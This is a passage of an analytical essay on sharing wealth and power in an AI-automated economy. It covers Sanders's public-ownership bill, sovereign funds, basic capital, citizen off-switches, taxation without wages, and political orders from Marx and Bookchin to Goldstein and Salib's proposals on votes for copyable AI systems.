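OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026, two months before Sanders's bill. According to Roll Call, the fund would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people with no investments. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the company's ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* cites reports that OpenAI might donate some of its shares to start the fund. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman privately pitched a government stake to Trump's officials well before Sanders spoke publicly about one.

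Trump told reporters in early June that a public stake would be "a beautiful thing" and would make Americans rich (Axios, *Trump*, 2026). He was discussing voluntary stakes, not a tax (Axios, *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance said Trump preferred "pre-distribution" to giving away cash (Tom's Hardware, *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*). The term usually means making ownership more equal from the start instead of taxing income afterwards.

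In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the US government a 5 per cent stake in the company. Altman's idea was for all the leading AI companies to do the same, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). A person familiar with the talks told Axios that they were very preliminary (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026). Axios pointed out that a stake would give the government a financial interest in its own decisions about whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model.

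The findings in Sanders's bill cite OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk as supporters of sharing AI wealth, but none of the proposals they quote involves giving up half a company. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists basic income, sovereign wealth funds and shared equity as options if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels, but says the company is less certain about what would work in that case. In an Associated Press interview published by Newsday, Sanders said that people like Altman and Trump might be hoping to "buy off the public" with 5 per cent. That would amount to only $102 a person.

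Roll Call judged in June that Sanders's bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats then won both houses in November and will take control in January 2027, as the law firm WilmerHale reported in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). The bill lapses when the current Congress ends that month, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it. Trump could veto it, and Congress would need two-thirds majorities in both houses to override him.

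A small voluntary stake faces fewer obstacles. Trump's administration has already taken stakes in more than a dozen companies under existing laws, according to American Action Forum, and Zuckerman names the chip maker Intel as one of them. The Congressional Research Service reports that, as of July, the White House had released no details of a plan for AI companies.

### How much control each proposal gives people

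Trammell and Ho rank ways of sharing the income from machines by how much control each gives people over the machines, not by how much money the state raises. Gifts from the rich rank lowest, followed by universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. A sovereign wealth fund gives people somewhat more control, because the state can vote as a shareholder and collect dividends even if a company moves abroad. Universal basic capital, which gives each person their own shares, ranks higher. The highest-ranked option would also give people devices that could shut down particular machines.

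The scale becomes more useful if each option has to survive a hostile government, a hostile owner and a citizen who wants to sell.

| Option | Hostile government | Hostile owner | Citizen who wants to sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts from the rich | Seizes the donors' wealth | Stops giving | Has nothing to sell |
| Universal basic income | Stops paying | Evades tax | Could borrow against future payments unless the law forbids it |
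| Sovereign wealth fund | Keeps the income | Has to deal with one large shareholder | Has nothing to sell |
| Universal basic capital | Has to take shares from millions of people | Outvotes or cheats small shareholders | Can end up with nothing |
| Basic capital with off switches | Has to disable millions of switches | Risks a shutdown | Can sell the machine and the switch |

Gifts could be more reliable than they sound. Trammell and Ho imagine robot owners who each make a yearly payment to the public and stop cooperating with any owner who doesn't. Taxation works in a similar way, since rich people's taxes help fund the courts that make other rich people pay. But if the owners all agreed to stop giving, nobody would be left to punish them. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on this arrangement.

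A basic income is simple to run, and people who wanted more control could use it to buy shares or a small farm. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why the state might hand out capital instead. People may save too little because they trust the payments to continue. Widespread ownership may protect everyone from domination by a few, so each person who buys shares helps others without being paid for it. And some investments may be open only to large investors, or cheaper when the state buys in bulk.

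A sovereign wealth fund protects the public well against hostile owners but poorly against a hostile government. At $7 trillion, Sanders's fund would bring in about 7 per cent as much as the federal government now collects, so the government would still need taxpayers. A fund large enough to support everyone, at $274 trillion, would be more dangerous, because it would bring in more than two and a half times current federal revenue and the government could ignore taxpayers, as Kuwait's does.

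Basic capital spreads that risk across many individual shareholders, but this protects them less than it appears to, because shares are entries in a register and officials can freeze many accounts with one order. Small shareholders are also easy to cheat. Someone who controls a robot company could make it buy electricity at inflated prices from another company they own, leaving no profit to pay out. A public fund with half the votes could stop this more easily than 340 million people with a few shares each. Trammell and Ho accept that a democratically run fund might therefore give citizens more control than shares of their own.

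If people are allowed to sell their shares, ownership can end up concentrated in a few hands. In 1992 Russia's government began giving every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply because they needed cash or did not know what the vouchers were worth, and a small number of buyers ended up with much of Russian industry.

In 1971 the US Congress settled Alaska Natives' land claims partly by giving them shares in new regional companies, which they could not sell for twenty years. Congress later extended the restriction unless a company's shareholders voted to lift it. This kept the companies Native-owned. But only people alive in December 1971 received shares automatically, so many children born later got none unless they inherited some or the company voted to include them. A scheme to give the whole public shares in automated production would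 need both a limit on sales and a way to provide for people not yet born.

### Machines that citizens could switch off

Trammell and Ho include off switches mainly to show how far control could go. Each citizen would own particular equipment and have a device to direct it, shut it down or destroy it. With these devices, people could stop production much as strikers do now, even if robots did all the work.

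If a hundred million adults each controlled an equal part of the machines, one person who shut down their part would stop only a hundred-millionth of production. To have much effect, people would have to act together, as in a strike, and they would need enough food and savings to hold out. The owners of full warehouses could probably hold out longer, as Adam Smith said masters could in disputes with their workers.

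Owners could also build new machines without switches. If the number of machines grew by 18 per cent a year and only the original ones had switches, citizens would control about half of all machines after four years and less than 4 per cent after twenty. The law would therefore have to require switches on new machines, and inspectors would have to check that they worked.

Switches would also create dangers. Someone might shut down a hospital's power supply out of spite or for ransom, and a foreign enemy might learn to trigger every switch at once. Trammell and Ho warn of "immense risks" in putting destruction mechanisms into critical infrastructure. Engineers could reduce these risks by leaving out hospitals and water supplies, allowing shutdowns but not destruction, and requiring several thousand people to act before anything stopped. But each safeguard would make it harder for ordinary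 people to use the switches against a government that was arresting organisers.

A more limited version, in which households own solar panels and robots that run without permission from a remote server, might be practical sooner. Households would gain less influence over the national economy, but nobody could cut off everything they needed by changing one company's software.

### Taxes that would still work without wages

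All these options except gifts require the government to raise money or acquire shares, and governments now rely heavily on taxing wages. If wages make up 60 per cent of national income and the government taxes them at 30 per cent, it collects 18 per cent of national income. If wages shrank to 5 per cent of national income, the same tax rate would raise only 1.5 per cent, and even a 100 per cent tax on wages would raise 5 per cent.

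Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, expect taxes on spending to take over first. People who live on their wealth pay such a tax, and it does not discourage them from saving. If the tax adds 25 per cent to every price, a person with $1,000 can buy $800 worth of goods today, or invest the money at 10 per cent and buy $880 worth next year, which is still a 10 per cent gain. If the government instead took half of her investment income, she would gain only 5 per cent by waiting.

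Under a spending tax, someone who lives entirely on a government payment would hand part of it back, so most of the useful revenue would have to come from people with wages or wealth. Korinek and Lockwood combine the tax with an equal payment to everyone, which makes the whole system favour the poor. The tax can pay for a basic income, but it may not make ownership any less concentrated, because an owner who spends little and reinvests the rest pays little tax and can keep gaining power over the economy.

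Korinek and Lockwood would also tax rents heavily, including those from land, radio frequencies and unique collections of data. A tax on the value of land does not reduce the amount of land. This advantage matters more if people spend a growing share of their money on land as machine-made goods get cheaper.

They are more cautious about taxing robots and computing power. A tax on a bakery's robots would discourage it from buying them and make its bread more expensive. They would tax AI services only when a final consumer buys them. Countries with a value-added tax can do this through their existing systems, because businesses reclaim the tax on what they buy. The United States has no national value-added tax, though most states charge sales tax.

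Taxes on spending could also fail if AI systems came to use most resources for their own purposes, because the systems might spend very little on anything that people consume. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing AI capital to harvesting. Taking too much now leaves less capital to grow, but taking too little leaves people needlessly poor. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists often put at about 4 per cent. If the capital grew by 18 per cent a year before tax, both the capital and the tax revenue would still grow by about 14 per cent a year after tax.

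By comparison, Sanders's fund would pay out 5 per cent of a half stake in the companies, or 2.5 per cent of their total value. The 4 per cent figure depends on a highly simplified model and assumes that somebody can make the AI systems or their owners pay. Korinek and Lockwood favour acquiring shares early, through public funds or basic capital, as insurance in case AI becomes far more valuable than anyone expects. Doing so would also be easier politically while the companies still need workers, customers and permits.

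### People in countries without AI companies

The findings in Sanders's bill describe AI as a public resource that gets its value from "humanity’s collective intelligence", but the fund would pay only people in the United States. If the same $350 billion went to everyone in the world, each person would get about $42 a year.

The bill would also take from some foreign investors. Norway's oil fund and pension funds in other countries own shares in many American technology companies. Issuing new shares to the American public would halve the stakes of all existing shareholders in the AI businesses, including these funds.

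One advantage of Korinek and Lockwood's approach is that a country without AI companies can still tax its residents when they buy AI services, as many countries already tax foreign films and software. But a country whose people had lost their export jobs to AI would have little spending to tax. The companies' home government might also press it to drop the tax. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies' digital revenue after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

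Such a country could buy foreign shares, as Norway does. Zuckerman notes that Norway's fund owns more than 2 per cent of all European shares. However, a country earning a 5 per cent return would need to invest $20,000 per person to pay each resident $1,000 a year. Where average income is $2,000 a year, that is ten times the country's annual income. Britain launched a £500 million fund for domestic AI companies in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, but it comes to only about £7 per resident.

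Owning foreign shares also means depending on a foreign government. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The United States could do the same to a country that lived on dividends from American AI companies.

International plans are still at an early stage. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants for 14 projects. In one, experts from several countries will study how governments could prepare and coordinate. Others will compare forms of shared ownership and ways to tax an AI economy. The projects will report in 2027.

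Some countries without leading AI companies have things that those companies need. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that the most advanced chip factories depend on, and other countries have copper, lithium or plenty of sun and empty land. These countries could charge for access, as oil states do, and their rents might rise as machines became more plentiful. Countries with none of these would have to rely on emigration or aid. Voters and owners abroad would decide how much aid to send, and the recipients would have no vote in those countries and no power to tax the owners.

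## Political orders proposed for a society of plenty

Public funds, dividends and taxes all need a government to run them. Some philosophers and socialists have argued that people could do without one if goods were abundant enough, because they would have nothing left to fight over. Others expect people to keep disagreeing, and have designed political orders for a rich, automated society.

### Whether plenty would make government unnecessary

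The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of Justice* (1751) that rules about property would be useless if nature gave everyone all they could want without any work. A man whose loaf was taken could reach for another just as good, so he would gain nothing by calling the first one his. People already treat air this way. Hume added that where land is plentiful and water is scarce, people may own the water but not the land.

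Karl Marx, in *Critique of the Gotha Programme* (1875), expected communism to develop in two phases. In the first, people would still earn what they consumed. A worker who put in 40 hours might get a certificate for goods that took 30 hours to make, after deductions for new machines, schools and people unable to work. Marx thought this was unfair, because a strong worker would earn more than a weak one, and a worker with children would share the same amount among more people. Society could give to each "according to his needs" only in the second phase, when wealth flowed "more abundantly". Full automation would rule out the first phase, because people who did no work would earn no certificates.

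In *Anti-Dühring* (1877), Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels argued that plenty would allow the state to disappear. While nearly everyone has to work all day to produce enough, he wrote, a small group handles government, law and science and uses that position to exploit the rest, and the state keeps the exploited in their place. Once industry can produce enough for all, society can take over the factories and end class divisions. The state then has nobody left to repress, and "the government of persons is replaced by the administration of things".

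*Whither the State?* finds two separate ideas in what Marx and Engels wrote about the state. In one, a revolution immediately changes how people take part in government, so the state is no longer a force outside society. In the other, which is closer to the argument from plenty, government fades gradually until only administration remains.

### What plenty would not settle

Hume's argument works only for things that people can replace without effort, which excludes land and positional goods such as the top job in an orchestra. Engels avoids the problem of violence by defining the state as a tool of one class. But homicides occurred among the !Kung even though they had no classes, so a classless society may still need to stop people from killing each other.

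People would also disagree about questions of value, such as whether parents may choose their children's genes. Some decisions, such as those about the climate or going to war, bind everybody whichever way they go. Administering things often means governing people too, since an engineer who chooses the site for a reservoir also decides whose valley will be flooded.

The Soviet state took over the factories and did not fade away, but Engels could fairly reply that it never produced plenty and that poverty causes much of the violence. He still gives no good reason why the people who administer an abundant supply would not use it to control everyone else, the way Kuwait's officials use pensions.

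Hume described how this could go wrong. He imagined rational creatures who lived among humans but were too weak to resist them. He thought people ought to treat the creatures gently but would owe them no justice, and the creatures would have no secure property: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions." Marx similarly wrote that workers without property can live only with the owners' permission.

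Hume imagined rational creatures too weak to resist us, and argued that we would owe them gentle treatment but not justice, and that they could hold no property. Full automation could put most people in that position even while goods were plentiful, because their access to those goods would depend on the owners' kindness. Hume was explaining where the rules of property come from. Anyone who thinks the weak have rights regardless of their power can reject his view of what the strong owe them, but it is harder to dismiss his account as a prediction of how the strong would treat them.

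### Plenty behind patents and licences

The American writer Peter Frase described a milder version of this danger in *Four Futures* (2011). He assumed machines would do all the work, then asked whether resources would be abundant and whether people would be equal. Equality leads to communism if resources are abundant and to socialism if they are scarce. Hierarchy with scarcity leads to "exterminism", in which the rich no longer need the poor and may get rid of them. Hierarchy with abundance leads to "rentism", in which owners keep charging for things that cost almost nothing to make.

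Frase illustrates rentism with the replicator from *Star Trek*, a machine that makes any object at the press of a button. Under rentism, Captain Picard would need a licence for the machine and would pay a fee to whoever owned the design for each cup of tea he made. He could not ask a friend to replicate a replicator for him, because the friend's licence would forbid it. The owner of a patent or copyright can restrict what other people do with their own copies, whereas someone who sells ordinary property, such as a cup of coffee, cannot tell the buyer how to drink it.

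Tractors are still expensive to make, but they show how a manufacturer can keep control of a machine after selling it. Modern tractors run on the manufacturer's software, and for years many owners could not complete some repairs without a dealer's computer. In 2023, Colorado passed a law that requires manufacturers of farm equipment to share their tools and manuals.

Frase thought rentism would suffer from a shortage of customers, since people need money to pay the fees. He expected some jobs to remain for designers, marketers, lawyers and guards, but software and drones could take over much of that work. Owners as a group would then want to tax themselves to give customers money, but each owner would prefer that the others pay.

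This problem may be less serious than Frase suggests, since the owners could trade with each other. The legal limits on ownership may be a greater weakness. Patents usually last 20 years, after which anybody may use the design. Owners would therefore have to keep inventing better designs or persuading legislators to extend their rights, as American copyright owners did in 1998, when Congress added 20 years to copyrights.

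### Bookchin's assemblies

Murray Bookchin, an American writer, wanted a society of plenty without owners or a state. An essay in his *Post-scarcity anarchism* (1971), *The Forms of Freedom* (1968), describes how people would govern themselves. All the adults of a neighbourhood would meet in an assembly to decide policy. Committees would carry out its decisions, and the assembly could dismiss committee members at any time. There would be no separate police force or army, only "the armed people in permanent assembly". Young people would leave the big cities to found small communities, and older people would follow.

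*Father of Social Ecology and Anarcho-Communalism* explains that Bookchin's proposed society relied on renewable energy and on machines productive enough to end scarcity. According to *Towards a Liberatory Technology, Part 2*, the machines would be small and able to do many jobs, so that a decentralised community could use them.

Bookchin took his models from ancient Athens and revolutionary Paris. In Athens thousands of male citizens met on a hill to decide on war and taxes and to judge the conduct of their generals. About one citizen in six held some public post at any time. Citizens drew lots for a president, who kept the state seal for one day and could never serve again. In Paris in the early 1790s, 48 neighbourhood assemblies called sections met in the evenings, often in churches. They ran their own police, elected judges and sent people to the countryside to buy food. Bookchin acknowledged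 that Athens kept slaves and excluded women. Neither city met any of the four conditions, since goods were short, both depended on people's work and weapons, and even Paris had only about 700,000 people.

Bookchin thought both systems fell because neither city was rich enough to end class conflict, but his own account of Paris suggests another cause. The sections helped the Jacobins, a radical party, win control of the national Convention. The Convention then limited the sections to two meetings a week, took away their judges and gave their duties to paid officials. Plentiful bread might have calmed the city, but it would not have stopped the Convention from taking power from the sections.

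Bookchin also admired the anarchist unions that ran much of Barcelona's economy from 1936 until government troops defeated them in 1937. A federation of communes would face the same danger from any neighbour with a stronger army, and automated weapons would make it worse.

### A dispute over a shared power plant

Suppose five communes share a power plant on a river. The plant is in Weir, which has 20,000 people, and the other four communes have 2,000 each. Running it at full power in winter keeps everybody warm, but the hot water it releases kills the fish in Ford, a commune downstream.

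Under Bookchin's design, Ford's assembly would debate the problem and ask for lower output. Each commune would then discuss the request and send a delegate with instructions to a joint council. The delegates could look for a compromise, such as cooling ponds, but would have to take it back to their assemblies for approval, and Weir might vote against it. In his later work, Bookchin let the majority decide such matters for the whole federation. The result would then depend on how the federation counted votes, because four communes with 8,000 people in total could overrule Weir's 20,000 if each commune had one vote, while Weir could overrule everyone else if each person had one.

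If Weir lost and kept the plant at full power anyway, somebody would have to make it stop. Jeremy Brecher, a labour historian, asked Bookchin a similar question about a commune that polluted a river. According to New Politics' *Bookchin's Political Vision*, Bookchin replied in 1990 that people in an ecological society would not behave like that. The next year he wrote that the majority of the federation "has every right to prevent such malfeasances", but he did not say how. In *The Next Revolution* (2015), a posthumous collection, he says the community should correct violations of rights gently if possible and "forcefully" if not.

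The other communes could not easily cut off Weir's supplies, because Weir has the plant. They might have to send their armed residents to take over the plant. A federation that outvotes a member and sends armed people to enforce the result is hard to distinguish from a small state. Bookchin would say it has no professional rulers, which is a real difference, but the people of Weir would still be obeying an order they had voted against.

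Small-scale technology would prevent some of these disputes. If Ford and the others had their own solar panels and batteries, they could do without the plant and would have less reason to tolerate the damage. But they would still share the river, and they would need chips and metals. Nobody has found a way to run a small, cheap version of an advanced chip factory.

### Hidden leaders

The American political scientist Jo Freeman explained in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* (1972) why groups without official leaders still have leaders. She drew on her experience in the women's liberation movement, where many groups refused to have officers or rules. In any group, some members are friends who talk between meetings, listen to each other more than to other members, and often settle matters before the others arrive, though not necessarily by design. Because nobody elected them, nobody can vote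 them out, and newcomers may not know who makes the decisions. Freeman recommended that groups assign specific tasks to people by open procedures, hold them responsible, rotate the jobs and share information widely.

Bookchin saw the same thing happen in the Clamshell Alliance, a movement of thousands that opposed a nuclear reactor at Seabrook, New Hampshire, in the 1970s. It decided by consensus, so a single objection could block a proposal. In *What is Communalism?*, he recalls that a small, close-knit faction pressed objectors to "stand aside" and not vote, then announced that everyone agreed. He was on the losing side, so his account may be unfair to the faction, but it closely matches Freeman's argument. He concluded that large groups should decide by majority vote, because a defeated minority can then keep arguing openly and try to reverse the decision. In *The Next Revolution* he also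 called for a "clear, concise, and detailed allocation of power". *Bookchin Breaks with Anarchism* (Biehl, 2007) reports that by 1995 he was telling the people closest to him that he was no longer an anarchist.

Bookchin's assemblies have votes, committees and recall, which provide much of the formal structure that Freeman wanted. Informal leaders could still emerge, because not everybody can take part equally. If each of 2,000 residents spoke for three minutes, one debate would last 100 hours. The political scientist Frank Bryan studied more than a thousand town meetings in Vermont, Bookchin's home state, for *Real Democracy* (2004). On average, about a fifth of registered voters attended, and fewer than half of those spoke.

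People who did not have to earn a living would have more time for meetings, but the engineers at Weir would still know far more about the plant than anyone who might want to dismiss them. An AI adviser could narrow that gap, but residents would then need to know who had chosen it and who could change its instructions.

### Markets governed by democracy

Goldstein and Salib would keep and adapt the institutions that rich democracies already have. They doubt that literal post-scarcity will ever arrive. People with nearly everything they want may still slightly prefer one thing to another, and if the population keeps growing, each person's share may not be enormous. They therefore expect that people will still need prices and governments will still correct market failures.

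Their argument about public goods relies on selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone with some part in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Leaders can reward supporters with private goods, such as cash, or with public goods, which benefit everyone.

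Suppose a country has a million adults, all in the selectorate, and its leader has $100 million to spend. Flood defences would use the whole budget and be worth $500 to each person. The leader could instead divide the money among the winning coalition.

| Supporters the leader needs | Cash for each supporter | Value of flood defences to each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $500 |
| 200,000 | $500 | $500 |
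| 500,001 | $200 | $500 |

A dictator who needs the support of 1,000 generals and officials will give them cash, while an elected leader who needs a majority will build the flood defences. The dictator may not have to pay the full $100,000, because a general who helped a rival take over might lose his place. The rival could choose any 1,000 supporters from a million people, and if he chose at random, the general would have a one in a thousand chance of keeping his place. The general will therefore stay loyal for less, and the dictator can keep the rest.

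The theory is plausible, but the evidence for it is disputed. In 2008 Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued that many of the book's statistical results no longer held under a more standard way of controlling for democracy. The theory's creators answered with new tests that supported it.

Even if the theory is right, it gives more assurance about flood defences than about incomes, because a basic income is a private good. A majority of 500,001 voters could pay themselves $200 each and leave out the other 499,999. American voters accepted something like this when Congress cut cash aid for poor mothers in 1996.

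Goldstein and Salib also value democracy because it can correct mistakes. Voters can notice that things are going badly and vote the government out, even if they don't know which policy is best. The losers accept the result because they may win next time. Goldstein and Salib think correcting mistakes will matter more in the far future, when policies will be harder to judge in advance and a dictator might live for a very long time. But an election can correct only mistakes that the next government can undo. If ministers had let one company's AI run the police, their successors might not be able to take back control.

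Their third argument is about compromise. Future societies may include enhanced humans and many kinds of AI, with a wider range of values than people have now. Elections give each group some influence, legislatures let them bargain, and rights protect those who lose. In the power-plant dispute, a legislature could tax the plant for heating the river, and a court could order Weir to pay, with police enforcing the order if necessary. Weir might dislike the outcome as much as it would under Bookchin's design, but everyone would know beforehand who had authority to decide.

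### Votes for AI systems that can be copied

Goldstein and Salib point out that if AI systems could vote and anybody could copy them, people could buy elections by buying computing power. Suppose a country has 10 million human voters, and it costs $5 to copy an AI system and run it long enough to vote. Anyone with a little over $50 million could outvote the whole population.

They suggest several remedies. A country could deny the vote to AI systems that simply do what their owners want, since the owners would otherwise have many votes. It could limit how many copies of an AI system anyone makes. It could require each new AI voter to have randomly varied political views, so that a company that made a million of them would not get a million votes for its own views. Or it could cap the AI systems' combined share of the vote. They would put many of these rules in the constitution, so that an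 ordinary majority could not repeal them.

A cap would still leave AI voters with much influence. If they were limited to a fifth of all votes, there would be 2.5 million AI votes for every 10 million human ones. A party that won all the AI votes would need just over 37.5 per cent of the human votes for a majority. Denying the vote to obedient systems would avoid this, but officials would have to tell which systems were obedient, and their owners would have a strong incentive to hide it.

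Human voters might prefer to exclude AI systems altogether. Goldstein and Salib leave open whether voters should, because that depends partly on whether AI systems have well-being that matters morally. If they do, a billion AI systems without votes would be in much the same position as Hume's weak creatures, unless they were strong enough to resist.

### Whether democracy would survive the transition

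Goldstein and Salib mostly describe what would happen if advanced AI arrived in societies that were already democratic and stayed that way. Their account leaves out much of the world. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden estimated that 72 per cent of people lived under autocratic governments in 2024.

They draw encouragement from the Industrial Revolution. Marx predicted that capitalism would end in crisis, they write, but liberal institutions responded with higher wages, welfare states and wider political power. They are right about the outcome but say little about how workers achieved it. After Britain's Reform Act of 1832, about four in five men still could not vote, and Parliament did not give the vote to all men until 1918. In between, workers organised unions and went on strike, and Britain fought a world war that needed millions of soldiers. Workers had leverage that full automation would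 take away, so the Industrial Revolution is weak evidence about what democracies would do if workers had no such leverage.

Wealth is a better reason for optimism about democracy. In *Modernization: Theories and Facts* (1997), Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. But in 2022 the European Parliament declared that Hungary, which is far richer than Argentina was then, had become an "electoral autocracy" under a government that kept winning elections. Every rich democracy has also needed its people's work and obedience, so nobody can tell how much of their stability came from wealth alone.

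Selectorate theory itself gives a reason for doubt. A leader would rather need 1,000 supporters than 500,001, because a small coalition is much cheaper to satisfy. Automated officials and police could let a leader rule with a small coalition. The theory explains how leaders behave given the size of their coalition, but not what keeps the coalition large.

Goldstein and Salib reply that no institution in history has had uncontested military and economic dominance, and that they see no obvious path from AI in a democracy to such dominance. Separate branches of government, elections and individual rights all exist to prevent it. But Davidson and colleagues describe a path to it in their account of AI-enabled coups. Goldstein and Salib make a good case that democracy would still be worth having in a society of plenty, but a weaker case that it would last.

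### Objecting and leaving

| Order | Who makes the rules | Who enforces them | What a dissenter can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marx and Engels's communism | Society as a whole, through a common plan | Nobody, once the state has died out | Argue about the plan, with no separate body to appeal to |
| Frase's rentism | Legislatures, under pressure from licence owners | Courts, police and locks in the machines | Use free designs, copy illegally or find a country that ignores the licences |
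| Bookchin's communes | Local assemblies, and a federation for shared matters | Armed residents | Speak, vote, try to reverse the decision or move to another commune |
| Goldstein and Salib's liberalism | Elected legislatures, within a constitution | Courts and police | Vote, publish, sue or move to another jurisdiction |

Moving may be harder than the table suggests, because Ford's assembly could refuse to admit someone who had quarrelled with Weir's, and liberal countries don't have to admit each other's citizens.

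In *Anarchist Automation*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) tries to make it easier for people to leave a service provider without having to move. He borrows Bookchin's federation of local assemblies but keeps a democratic state to enforce the rules and help pay for services. Every essential service, from energy and food to communication, would need at least two independent providers, and none could withhold the data, keys or equipment a customer needed to switch. Digital goods that cost nothing to copy would be free, and everyone would get a guaranteed minimum of scarce goods, whether or not they could contribute. Garrido-Merchán does not explain how a country would adopt this plan. Duplication would also add costs, since two small power plants usually cost more to run than one large one, but a family that fell out with one provider could still get electricity from the other.
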